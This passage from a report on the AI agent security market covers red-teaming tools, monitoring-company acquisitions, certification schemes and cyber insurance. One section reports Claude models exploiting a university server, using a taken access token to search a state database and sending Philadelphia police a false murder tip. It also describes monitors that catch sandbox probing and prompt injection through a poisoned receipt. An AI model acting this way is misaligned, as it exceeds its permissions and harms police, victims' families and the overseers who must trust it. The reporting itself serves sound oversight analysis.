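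Anyone could check for favouritism, because the code is public. A researcher could run the same attacks on an OpenAI model and a rival, using the versions of Promptfoo from before and after the sale. Graders from two different developers and some human readers could then mark the answers. Buyers of antivirus software could never check a laboratory's private collection of malware this way. The managed service is harder to examine, because OpenAI could change it without publishing the code.

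### Who still sells independent tests

Agent Security Index lists six commercial red-teaming platforms. Mindgard, Adversa AI and Gray Swan are still independent. The security company Zscaler announced its purchase of SPLX in November 2025, the software company Anaconda announced that it was buying Enkrypt AI in August 2026, and CrowdStrike agreed to buy Dreadnode in November. None of these buyers is a major developer of language models, so their tools don't have OpenAI's conflict of interest. Adversa AI, Gray Swan and Enkrypt AI may instead have the guardrail seller's conflict, since they all sell protection for live agents as well as tests.

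Enkrypt AI is the only one of the six to publish its prices. It has a free plan, and paid plans start at $149 a month. The others compete with ten open-source tools on the same list. Ownership is also an issue among those tools, because Nvidia maintains garak, Microsoft maintains PyRIT and Tencent maintains A.I.G, and all three companies develop their own language models. The clearest exceptions are Inspect, from Britain's AI Security Institute, and AgentDojo, a set of prompt-injection tests from the Swiss university ETH Zurich.

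OpenAI also invites outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research to assess its models and safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, but these evaluators are not testing the kettle shop's agent. The shop could run Promptfoo alongside a tool from another owner and compare the failures each finds. If the second tool finds a serious weakness that Promptfoo missed, the engineers will have learned something they could not have learned from either company's success rate.

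## Agent monitoring and the acquisition of AI security start-ups

Red teaming looks for weaknesses in an agent before customers use it, while monitoring products record what the agent does once it is handling real orders and money. In November and December 2026, two large security companies agreed to pay a total of about $1.1 billion for firms that sell monitoring products. CrowdStrike is buying Fiddler, and F5 is buying Zenity.

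### From a list of agents to a blocked refund

A large company may not know how many agents it has, because any team can set one up. Zenity's software starts by finding them, then records how each agent is configured, which tools it can use and what data it handles (Deutscher, 2026, *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M*). At the kettle shop, the software might find a second refund agent that the marketing team built and forgot about, and that can still pay any bank account.

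The software then flags permissions that an agent doesn't need. Deutscher gives the example of an agent that can change a database but only needs to read it. This may well be the product's most useful feature, because an agent can't misuse a permission it doesn't have, however cleverly someone words an attack. It is also close to OWASP's advice to limit what a misled model can do.

For the permissions that remain, an administrator describes in ordinary English what the agent must not do, and an AI assistant turns this into guardrails. The shop might write that refunds may go only to the card used for the purchase. Zenity's software checks every action against the rules. If a poisoned receipt causes the agent to try to pay the merchant, the software blocks the payment or, for a serious breach, shuts down the agent. It also saves the reasoning steps that led to the breach and identifies the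 user session that started them, so engineers can trace the problem to the receipt. Rules in ordinary English are easy to write but tend to leave things out, such as an exception to the shop's rule for customers whose cards have expired.

More of Fiddler's product is meant for use before an agent launches. Developers use it to try an agent with different models and settings and pick the least risky combination, according to Deutscher (2026), in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*. If the agent misbehaves, they can go through its reasoning to find the step that went wrong. Once the agent is live, a guardrail called Centor, made up of Fiddler's own models, filters malicious prompts and harmful output. CrowdStrike is also adding an "AI Kill Switch" to its own agent-security product. The switch depends on somebody noticing a problem. An administrator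 can then use it to shut down the agent, cut off its network access and keep it from restarting.

A monitoring product can block an action only if the action passes through it or the platform running the agent lets it intervene. Otto (2026) notes in *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* that platforms differ in how much control they allow Zenity, and that agents rarely stay on one platform. For example, if a platform reports a shop's refund only after paying it, the product can give the shop a useful record but can't prevent the loss.

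### Claims without outside measurements

Fiddler says Centor adds less than 80 milliseconds to each request it reviews. Dreadnode, a red-teaming company that CrowdStrike is buying along with Fiddler, advertises more than 100 ways of attacking an agent. Neither figure measures effectiveness, and no independent test seems to have measured what share of harmful actions Fiddler or Zenity blocks, or how often either blocks harmless ones. The public guardrail tests don't provide these measurements, because BELLS-O did not cover agents and SecureIQLab left out standalone firewalls for agents.

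Even a low error rate for single actions can add up over a long task. Suppose the shop's agent takes 20 harmless actions to settle a complaint, and the monitor wrongly blocks 0.1% of such actions. If the errors are independent, the chance that the monitor blocks at least one is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. Over a million such complaints, it would interrupt nearly 20,000. At 80 milliseconds a check, each customer would also wait up to 1.6 seconds longer, which is probably acceptable.

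A good test would give agents thousands of ordinary tasks and plant a few opportunities for harm among them. The tester would count the harmful actions the monitor stopped before they took effect and the harmless tasks it interrupted. It would also help to measure how long staff took to learn about the harmful actions that got through, as Mandiant does for intrusions.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

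Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions its Claude models took on real websites without being asked. These occurred during Anthropic's own tests and internal work, so they aren't evidence about Fiddler or Zenity. But they show that even an expert developer can miss such actions, which is one reason companies need monitoring.

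In one case described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, so it found a flaw in the university's server and used it to run commands there. In another, it took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and searched the agency's database without paying the fee. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop.

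The best-documented case began late on Saturday 18 July 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. It filled in the tip form on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police website marked the message as spam, so it never reached the staff who check tips.

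Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic's own report gives the second date as 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they had not known about the tip until Anthropic told them.

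Checking Claude's actions against its instructions would probably not have caught this, because Anthropic had ruled out logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and anything destructive, but not form submissions. F5's chief product officer, Kunal Anand, gives a similar reason why F5 wants Zenity. "A perfectly valid request can still be the wrong action," he wrote, so monitoring has to take into account what the agent is supposed to be doing. That might have been hard in this case, because the agent's job was to invent tasks for whatever page it landed on.

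The delay had more to do with which tests Anthropic reviewed first. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company began reviewing transcripts of its tests in July, starting with cybersecurity tests and only later widening the search to other tests in which Claude could reach the internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases of Claude gaining unauthorised access to real systems. The scan mistakenly left out a set of transcripts. Staff came across these in August, while gathering material for the outside evaluator METR, and found a fourth case among them, dating from January.

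Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and identified only the same four cases as serious. A person spending one minute on each would need about 77 years of full-time work, so there was little alternative to using a model. However, a model may overlook the same things as the models it is checking.

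Searching old transcripts finds harm only after it has happened, so Anthropic also monitors some tests as they run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The false tip didn't fit any of these categories, because the model was meant to use the open web in that test.

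Anthropic has since built tools that, in testing, blocked every case in its October report. This is a sensible minimum, but the developers knew the cases in advance, as antivirus developers did when their products detected every virus on the WildList. Anthropic evidently isn't relying on that result alone, since it has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

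Anthropic said that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". As Rijo points out, it did not report how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed for the October report or in what share of test runs Claude misbehaved. Outsiders therefore can't estimate how common such behaviour is. The incentives are also a problem, as they were with Anderson's cash machines. A false murder tip does Anthropic very little harm beyond bad publicity, and the police and the victim's family would have borne most of the harm if a detective had followed it up.

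### Who bought whom

Larger companies have bought or agreed to buy many of the start-ups from earlier sections, including Lakera, Prompt Security and Protect AI, the maker of LLM Guard. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* listed eight such purchases over 18 months and put the total at more than $2 billion, and the individual figures it gives add up to about $2.5 billion. Forrester marks several of these figures as approximate and does not say which ones the companies confirmed. F5 itself announced the price of CalypsoAI in a press release on Business Wire.

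| Announced | Buyer | Start-up | Main product | Price | Where the price comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | Cisco | Robust Intelligence | Model testing | About $500 million | Estimate in Forrester |
| April 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | Model scanning and guardrails | $650 million | Forrester |
| May 2025 | Tenable | Apex Security | Control of AI use | About $105 million | Forrester |
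| August 2025 | SentinelOne | Prompt Security | Monitoring of staff's AI use | About $250 million | Forrester |
| September 2025 | Cato Networks | Aim Security | Control of AI use | $300–350 million | Forrester |
| September 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | Guardrails and red teaming | $180 million | Official |
| September 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | Guardrails | About $300 million | Forrester |
| September 2025 | CrowdStrike | Pangea | Guardrails | $260 million | Forrester |
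| November 2025 | Zscaler | SPLX | Red teaming | Not known | |
| August 2026 | Anaconda | Enkrypt AI | Red teaming and guardrails | Not known | |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Fiddler and Dreadnode | Monitoring; red teaming | $495 million together | Press report |
| December 2026 | F5 | Zenity | Agent monitoring | About $700 million | Official |

The Wall Street Journal reported the combined price for Fiddler and Dreadnode, and Fiddler is thought to account for about four-fifths of it. F5 values the Zenity deal at about $700 million, but the headline of Globes' *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* (2026) gives $900 million. EconoTimes' *F5 Plans to Acquire Zenity for Approximately $700 Million* (2026) reports that F5 is also offering shares to keep Zenity's employees, and these shares may explain some of the gap.

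These purchases are small for the security industry. In November 2026 CrowdStrike agreed to pay $43.9 billion for Zscaler, a network-security company. The known prices in the table total less than a tenth of that. The Zscaler deal also affects the market for AI tools, because Zscaler owns SPLX. If CrowdStrike completes its purchases, it will own both SPLX and Dreadnode, two of the six commercial red-teaming platforms that Agent Security Index lists.

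### Why start-ups sell and platform vendors buy

A guardrail can be worth more to a platform vendor than to the start-up that made it. In an invented example, customers pay $60,000 a year for a guardrail that costs $20,000 per customer to provide. The start-up spends another $50,000 to find each customer, get through the customer's security review and negotiate a contract, so it loses $10,000 on each new customer in the first year. A platform vendor that already has a contract with the customer can add the guardrail at the next renewal for $5,000 and earn $35,000. The two companies can therefore agree on an acquisition price that benefits both, even if the guardrail never improves.

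Start-ups have other reasons to sell. Forrester mentions tight security budgets, an unstable economy and the difficulty small companies have in meeting every country's rules on where data and staff must be. The best free guardrails also match or beat many paid ones, which makes it hard to raise prices. Investors want a return, too. CalypsoAI had raised more than $40 million, according to Paladin Capital Group (2025), one of its investors, so its sale for $180 million brought in up to four and a half times what investors had put in.

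Platform vendors bought the start-ups for their engineers and customers, and because buying a product is faster than building one. Above all, Forrester writes, they did not want to be "the only major player without an AI security story". A bank with a large firewall contract may consider leaving its supplier if a rival lists agent security among its features and the supplier does not. Listing any agent security product may be enough to keep the bank, especially if the bank cannot tell a good monitor from a mediocre one.

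Some combinations should also produce better protection. F5's products sit between a company's agents and the applications and models they use, so F5 can block a request, but it may not have information about what the agent is supposed to be doing. Zenity has more information about the agent but can block only what each platform lets it block. Otto gives the example of an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation. With both products, F5 could block the instruction while the agent read the invitation and carried on with its work.

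F5 also plans to train Zenity's models on data from the traffic it handles, which could help them detect new attacks. No start-up could easily collect as much data. But customers should ask what data F5 will include, because an agent's traffic can contain messages from their own customers.

### What F5's forecasts assume

F5 expects Zenity to add $20 million to its revenue in the financial year that ends in September 2027. The companies plan to complete the deal between January and March, so the $20 million covers roughly six to nine months, or $27–40 million a year. F5 is therefore paying about 18 to 26 times Zenity's yearly revenue. It also lowered its forecast for adjusted earnings per share by 4.1% because of the cost of combining the products, and it doesn't expect its profit margins to grow again until its 2029 financial year.

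To estimate roughly how much growth the price requires, suppose F5 wants a return of 10% a year on its $700 million and keeps a quarter of Zenity's revenue as profit. It would need $70 million in yearly profit, and therefore $280 million in yearly revenue. Starting from $40 million and growing by 50% a year, Zenity would take almost five years to get there.

F5 might be satisfied with less revenue from Zenity itself if Zenity helps it retain customers or sell them more of its older products. Either way, the purchase pays off if customers buy and renew, which they may do without knowing how many harmful actions Zenity stops. F5 risked much less on its 2025 purchase of CalypsoAI, which it expected to make no material difference to its revenue or results.

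### Acquired products a year later

CalypsoAI's customers used it to test AI systems and put guardrails around them. F5 bought CalypsoAI and now sells products for the same two jobs under its own name, AI Red Team and AI Guardrails. It later bought SurePath AI, whose information about how a company uses AI helps F5 decide what to test and block. Entrepreneur India's *F5 Acquires SurePath AI, Launches AI Security Platform for CISOs* reports that F5 sells all of this as one platform. Customers can run it on networks with no internet connection, which a small start-up might have struggled to support. F5 has also published results from outside tests of the guardrail, but they don't include false-positive rates.

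Cisco's purchase of Robust Intelligence is the earliest acquisition in the table. Cisco built the company's technology into AI Defense, which had the best overall score in ML6's Dutch test in 2026. The result is some evidence against the idea that large companies ruin what they buy, though the test covered only four products and its author had worked with Cisco.

Check Point bought Lakera and still sells its guardrail as Lakera Guard. The guardrail flagged more harmful prompts in BELLS-O, published after the acquisition, than in CeSIA's earlier test, but it also flagged twice the share of harmless ones. Check Point might have made the filter stricter, but the two tests were too different to show what effect the acquisition had.

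Prompt Security was still updating its public directory of AI security start-ups in October 2026, more than a year after SentinelOne announced that it would acquire the company. The updates are useful to buyers, but they are also good advertising and show little about the state of Prompt Security's product.

CrowdStrike bought Pangea in 2025 to add AI detection and response to Falcon. A little over a year later, it agreed to buy Fiddler, whose Centor models also filter prompts. CrowdStrike may want Fiddler mainly for its monitoring, but it has little reason to maintain two prompt filters for long. If it retires one, some customers will have to move to a product they didn't choose and repeat their testing.

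None of these buyers seems to have published detection rates on the same tests before and after a purchase. Outsiders can follow changes to the code of an open-source tool such as Promptfoo after a sale, but a closed product can get better or worse without their knowing. Customers of an acquired company could check for such changes by rerunning the same set of test attacks and harmless requests after every major update.

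### Does bundling spread protection?

Bundling a mediocre guardrail with a platform can prevent more attacks than selling a better one separately, because more customers end up with it. Suppose 1,000 shops each face ten attacks a year. If guardrails are sold separately, 200 shops buy an excellent one that stops 90% of attacks, or 1,800 of the 10,000 total. If a platform vendor includes a mediocre guardrail in its contracts, 900 shops have one that stops 60% of attacks, or 5,400. Microsoft Defender helped home users in much the same way.

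The bundled guardrail loses its advantage if too many customers never switch on blocking. If two-thirds of the 900 shops leave it in log-only mode, it stops only 1,800 attacks, the same number as the excellent one. This is a realistic worry, because many companies in Ponemon's survey never let their web application firewalls block anything. A shop that chose and paid for a guardrail separately also has more reason to set it up properly. To settle the question, platform vendors would have to publish how many customers have switched on blocking, and F5 and CrowdStrike don't seem to have done so for their AI products.

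Bundling also makes it harder for independent sellers to compete. A customer who gets a guardrail as part of a larger contract pays nothing extra for it, so an independent seller has to show that its product is better by enough to justify $60,000 a year. That is difficult when few tests compare the two products on the customer's kind of traffic. A customer unhappy with the bundled guardrail is also unlikely to cancel a contract that covers its firewalls and laptops. Klein and Leffler's argument relied on customers leaving a seller who cheats them, and bundling makes leaving much more expensive.

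Start-ups are still competing, however. Prompt Security's directory still has hundreds of entries, and prices like Zenity's will encourage more people to start companies. But founders who hope to sell to a platform vendor have to impress its executives, who, according to Forrester, were looking for innovative products, expert staff and early success with large customers. None of these directly measures how well a product stops attacks, although a product that obviously failed would probably struggle to attract large customers.

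A few large vendors will also have more control over other companies' agents. In July 2024, one faulty update stopped computers around the world on the same morning. If thousands of companies let the same product block or shut down their agents, a faulty rule could stop all those agents at once.

Forrester advises customers to ask whether a product their supplier has just acquired will be part of the bundle or cost extra. The kettle shop could also ask for a separate price for the monitor and the right to drop it without losing its discount on everything else. It could then compare the monitor with an independent one each year, and its supplier would lose some money if the monitor did badly.

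## Privacy seals, hiring-bias audits and security certificates

A buyer who can't measure how well a guardrail or monitor works may settle for a document stating that the supplier meets some standard. Such evidence is called assurance, and companies in several older markets sell it. Website operators buy privacy seals, employers buy bias audits of their hiring software, and technology companies buy security reports. The company being examined usually pays the examiner, and others rely on the result.

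### Websites with a privacy seal

From 1997, TRUSTe let websites display its seal if they met its privacy requirements. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked whether sites with the seal were safer than others. He looked up about half a million of the web's most popular sites in data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman treated a site as untrustworthy if SiteAdvisor rated it badly.

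| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, so the seal was a reason to trust a site slightly less. Because complex sites have more ways to fail tests of trustworthiness, Edelman also compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, and TRUSTe's members still did worse.

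A weak entry standard can attract the wrong applicants. Suppose a seal costs $8,000 a year, about the top of TRUSTe's price range. A famous bookshop might gain only $5,000 from it, because customers already trust the shop. A site that sells its visitors' email addresses might gain $20,000, because few people would otherwise sign up. If both can pass, only the site that sells addresses will buy the seal. A strict check would exclude that site unless it stopped selling addresses.

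TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. Edelman reports that TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and that it had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 without finding that any required a member to change anything. TRUSTe also earned a fee only when it certified a site.

Sites should eventually stop buying a worthless seal, since visitors would learn to ignore it. Edelman suggests that visitors learn slowly, so worse sites can benefit from buying a seal after reputable early members have given it a good reputation. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 on its list in January 2006. The comparison is rough because he had to judge the early members by how they behaved years later.

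BBBOnLine checked applicants more thoroughly and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. Its members look safer in the table, but with only three bad sites among 287, the difference could be due to chance. The stricter seal also sold poorly. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

In its reply to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something before it passed. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. This objection has some merit, because TRUSTe's website seal set no limit on how much email a site could send, so a site could follow all the rules and still fail Edelman's test. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answered that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct.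 Both may be right, because a dubious site could improve to get the seal and still be worse than the average site without one, and the study did not measure improvement.

In November 2014 the FTC announced a case against TRUSTe. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc*, TRUSTe had promised to recheck its members every year but skipped more than 1,000 of these reviews between 2006 and January 2013. It had also recertified clients whose websites still called it a non-profit, years after it became a for-profit business in 2008. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) reported that its chief executive, Chris Babel, said the missed reviews involved clients on multi-year contracts, "the vast majority" of whom TRUSTe had reviewed every other year.

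TRUSTe paid $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed review. The FTC (2015) approved the final order the following March. The order also barred TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process and required detailed records of its children's privacy programme. The law blog Inside Privacy noted that the order mentioned no consequences for companies that held the seals.

### New York's hiring-bias audits

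Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to get a yearly independent bias audit of certain automated tools they use for hiring or promotion. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the tools.

The audit's main calculation compares the rates at which the software selects people from different groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and the software advances 50 of the men and 45 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 45%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9. The auditor does the same for racial groups and for combinations of race and sex. Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but other laws against discrimination still apply.

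When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If half the men and half the women do, the ratio of those shares is 1. But an employer might interview only the top 5%, who could nearly all be men, and the published ratio would not show this.

Missing data can also change the result. Suppose 20 more people applied without stating their sex. If all were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 120, or 37.5%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.9 to 0.75. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found that 83% of 116 published audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Where they had the numbers, they made the same extreme assumption and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. They did not think this case likely, and the figure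 fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law allows invented test data when an employer has too little of its own, and at least one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores will show little bias even if the tool is biased. Employers may also pool their data, so a company can post an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it.

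The audits were hard to find. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Most of the employers hire Cornell University graduates, so the rate may differ for other kinds of work.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used automated tools, some may still have been waiting for an auditor, and others may have posted an audit where the students could not find it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether it is covered. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers,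 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the companies that comply but not those that don't.

Employers with bad results also have a reason to hide them. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a far more expensive discrimination case. Several auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) said clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them. Auditors also said many tools, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8 for some group, yet only nine of the 386 ratios in Wright and colleagues' collection did. Some employers still publish bad results, since 53% of the audits in Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection had at least one ratio below 0.8.

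In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department responsible had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of which never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so benefits when employers worry about enforcement.

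The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because most complaints would have had trouble reaching the department and a missing audit does not show whether an employer broke the law. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including better handling of complaints, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

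### What a security certificate covers

A company that sells an AI product to a bank will probably need a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria, which cover security and, if the company chooses, related subjects such as privacy. The company decides on its own controls, such as removing a departing employee's access within a day, and hires an accounting firm to examine whether they meet the criteria. A Type 1 report covers the controls' design on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

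ISO/IEC 42001 is a newer standard for how an organisation manages AI. To meet it, an organisation has to assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks, keep records and correct problems it finds. Two international standards bodies publish the standard, but private certification companies issue the certificates, and national accreditation bodies can check those companies.

Neither document measures what a model does. Suppose the kettle shop's rules require red teaming before each new version of the refund agent. An auditor can check that the tests took place, a named manager approved the results and somebody followed up on failures. If the tests never included a poisoned receipt, the shop could pass the audit and such a receipt could still get the agent to pay the merchant. Assessors of web application firewalls under the payment-card rule have the same difficulty.

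A SOC 2 report can still be useful to someone who reads it because, unlike a badge on the supplier's website, it describes which systems the auditor examined and which controls failed. A bank, for example, can check whether the audit covered the AI product.

Start-ups now sell software that collects the evidence for these audits. One of them, Thoropass, also owns the accounting firm that carries out the audits, and it assigns an auditor on the first day. A promotional profile, YesPress' *Thoropass*, reports that customers have finished SOC 2 audits up to 60% faster. Much of that time may be saved by cutting wasted work, such as collecting the same screenshots twice. But an auditor whose colleagues sold the client its software may find it awkward to reject the evidence it collected. The client wants the report to close a sale, so it has little reason to ask for a stricter audit.

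### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, of producing compliance reports with little evidence to support them. Two former MIT students, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, had founded the company in 2023, and investors had valued it at $300 million. The writer, who used the name DeepDelver, claimed to be a former client, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

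DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleged that the company made up evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions for them and skipped major requirements while telling clients that they complied fully. DeepDelver also alleged that the auditing firms approved whatever they received.

Delve denied the allegations. According to the website AIChief, the company said that independent, accredited firms issued the reports, that clients could choose their own auditor, and that it supplied only draft templates, which were "not the same as 'pre-filled evidence'". Kaushik and Kocalar called the posts a smear campaign by "a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", but Kaushik admitted that Delve "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. According to Observatorio Global, a university site summarising TechCrunch's reporting, Delve removed some audit firms from its network and offered clients free new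 audits.

The coverage from March and April described no ruling by a court or regulator, so these remain allegations. Similar wording in many clients' reports is weak evidence of fraud, because templates would produce it too. An investigator would most need to check the claim that auditors' conclusions were written before any auditor had looked at the evidence, because templates would not explain that. Delve's decision to drop some auditors suggests that at least part of its network was poor, but doesn't prove that anyone faked a report.

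Delve faced commercial consequences before any official finding. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed it from its directory, and an Inc. newsletter reported that clients including Lovable and 11x were moving to rivals. This is some evidence that reputation can discipline a seller of certificates, at least after a detailed public accusation. Customers relying on the reports would have had trouble spotting the problem themselves, because a careless audit can produce the same opinion as a careful one.

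### The defence of certificates

Certificates can make companies do dull but useful work that they would otherwise put off, such as keeping a list of their AI systems and naming a person responsible for each. The kettle shop would have found its forgotten second refund agent by keeping such a list. Good records also help after an accident, because without them a customer who lost money can't show what happened.

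One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City because of the law, though it still used them elsewhere. That could protect applicants from a biased tool, but nobody knows whether the human decisions that replaced it were fairer. Public audits also let outsiders check the auditors. Without them, Gerchick and colleagues could not have discovered the random scores or calculated how much the missing data mattered. They recommend that future laws require a central public collection of audits, so that employers can't quietly replace or remove old ones.

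A written promise also gives a regulator something to enforce. The FTC could accuse TRUSTe of deception because TRUSTe had published its promise of annual reviews. A company that only hints that its product is safe is harder to pursue. Enforcement works best for checkable statements, such as a claim that a review took place. "We tested this agent against 500 hidden instructions and it followed three" would be easier to challenge than "we manage AI risk responsibly", and much more informative.

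Edelman proposed making certifiers liable when they carelessly approve a plainly untrustworthy site, which would give them a reason to reject some paying applicants. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that, at present, companies that relied on flawed certificates may face the liability themselves. A company that took this risk seriously would have a reason to pay for a stricter auditor, even if a cheaper one could supply the same certificate.

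## Cyber insurance and insurance for AI agents

An auditor usually collects the same fee whether or not the audited agent later causes harm, but an insurer pays for any harm its policy covers. Insurers therefore have a financial reason to find out which safety tools work. They should be able to see from their claims records which customers suffer losses, and they can charge those customers more or refuse to cover them until they improve. Customers would then save money by buying tools that prevent losses.

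Fire insurance is the usual precedent. In the 1700s Benjamin Franklin co-founded the Philadelphia Contributionship, which insured only buildings that met its safety standards. Those standards were a forerunner of modern building codes. NBC News' *Insurance companies are trying to avoid big payouts by making AI safer* reports that this example inspired Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents.

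### When a monitor pays for itself

Suppose the kettle shop's refund agent has a 10% chance each year of an incident that costs $200,000. The expected loss is $20,000 a year. An insurer adds 50% for its own costs and profit, and charges $30,000 a year.

A good monitor costs $8,000 a year and cuts the chance of an incident to 6%. The shop's premium falls by $12,000 to $18,000, leaving it $4,000 better off. A poor monitor costs $4,000 and cuts the chance only to 9%, which lowers the premium by $3,000 and leaves the shop $1,000 worse off.

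This works only if the insurer can tell the two monitors apart. If it asks only whether the shop has a monitor, and its customers are split evenly between the two kinds, it will charge everyone who answers yes for the average risk of 7.5%. The premium is then $22,500, a discount of $7,500.

| Monitor | Yearly cost | Chance of an incident | Shop's gain if the insurer can tell them apart | Shop's gain if it can't |
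| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | $8,000 | 6% | $4,000 | −$500 |
| Poor | $4,000 | 9% | −$1,000 | $3,500 |

If the insurer asks only the single question, the shop does best by buying the poor monitor. This is the lemons problem again, with the insurer unable to judge quality.

To learn the difference from its claims, the insurer would need data on about 1,200 customers using each monitor for a year. That would give it an 80% chance of distinguishing a 6% incident rate from a 9% one by the usual statistical standard. An insurer can collect that much data more easily on a whole class of tools than on one start-up's product.

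### Cyber claims and questionnaires

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from events such as data breaches and ransomware, is the closest existing test of whether insurers can influence which safety tools companies adopt. Ransomware attacks became more frequent and more costly from 2019, and some companies found it nearly impossible to get cover. The insurance broker Marsh listed 12 security controls that a company needed to avoid the risk of refusal. Insurers most often raised endpoint detection and response, the management of administrator accounts, and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

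Insurers were already imposing requirements when Marsh's parent company checked them against claims. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023, combined clients' answers to a security questionnaire with American claims data from November 2020 to November 2021. About 9.6% of the companies had a cyber event, including incidents they reported to the insurer that led to no payment. For each security control, the analysts divided the event rate among companies without it by the rate among companies with it, so a ratio of 2 means that companies without the control had events twice as often.

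| Control | Companies that had it | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enforcing secure settings on all systems (hardening) | 96% | 5.58 |
| Software that manages administrator rights on staff computers | 35% | 2.92 |
| Advanced endpoint security, an earlier kind of EDR | 82% | 2.23 |
| A security monitoring team, in-house or hired | 88% | 2.19 |
| Aiming to fix high-severity flaws within 7 days | 24% | 2.19 |
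| Testing staff with fake phishing emails every year | 89% | 1.76 |
| Aiming to fix critical flaws within 7 days | 53% | 1.57 |
| Opening email attachments in isolation before delivery | 75% | 1.56 |

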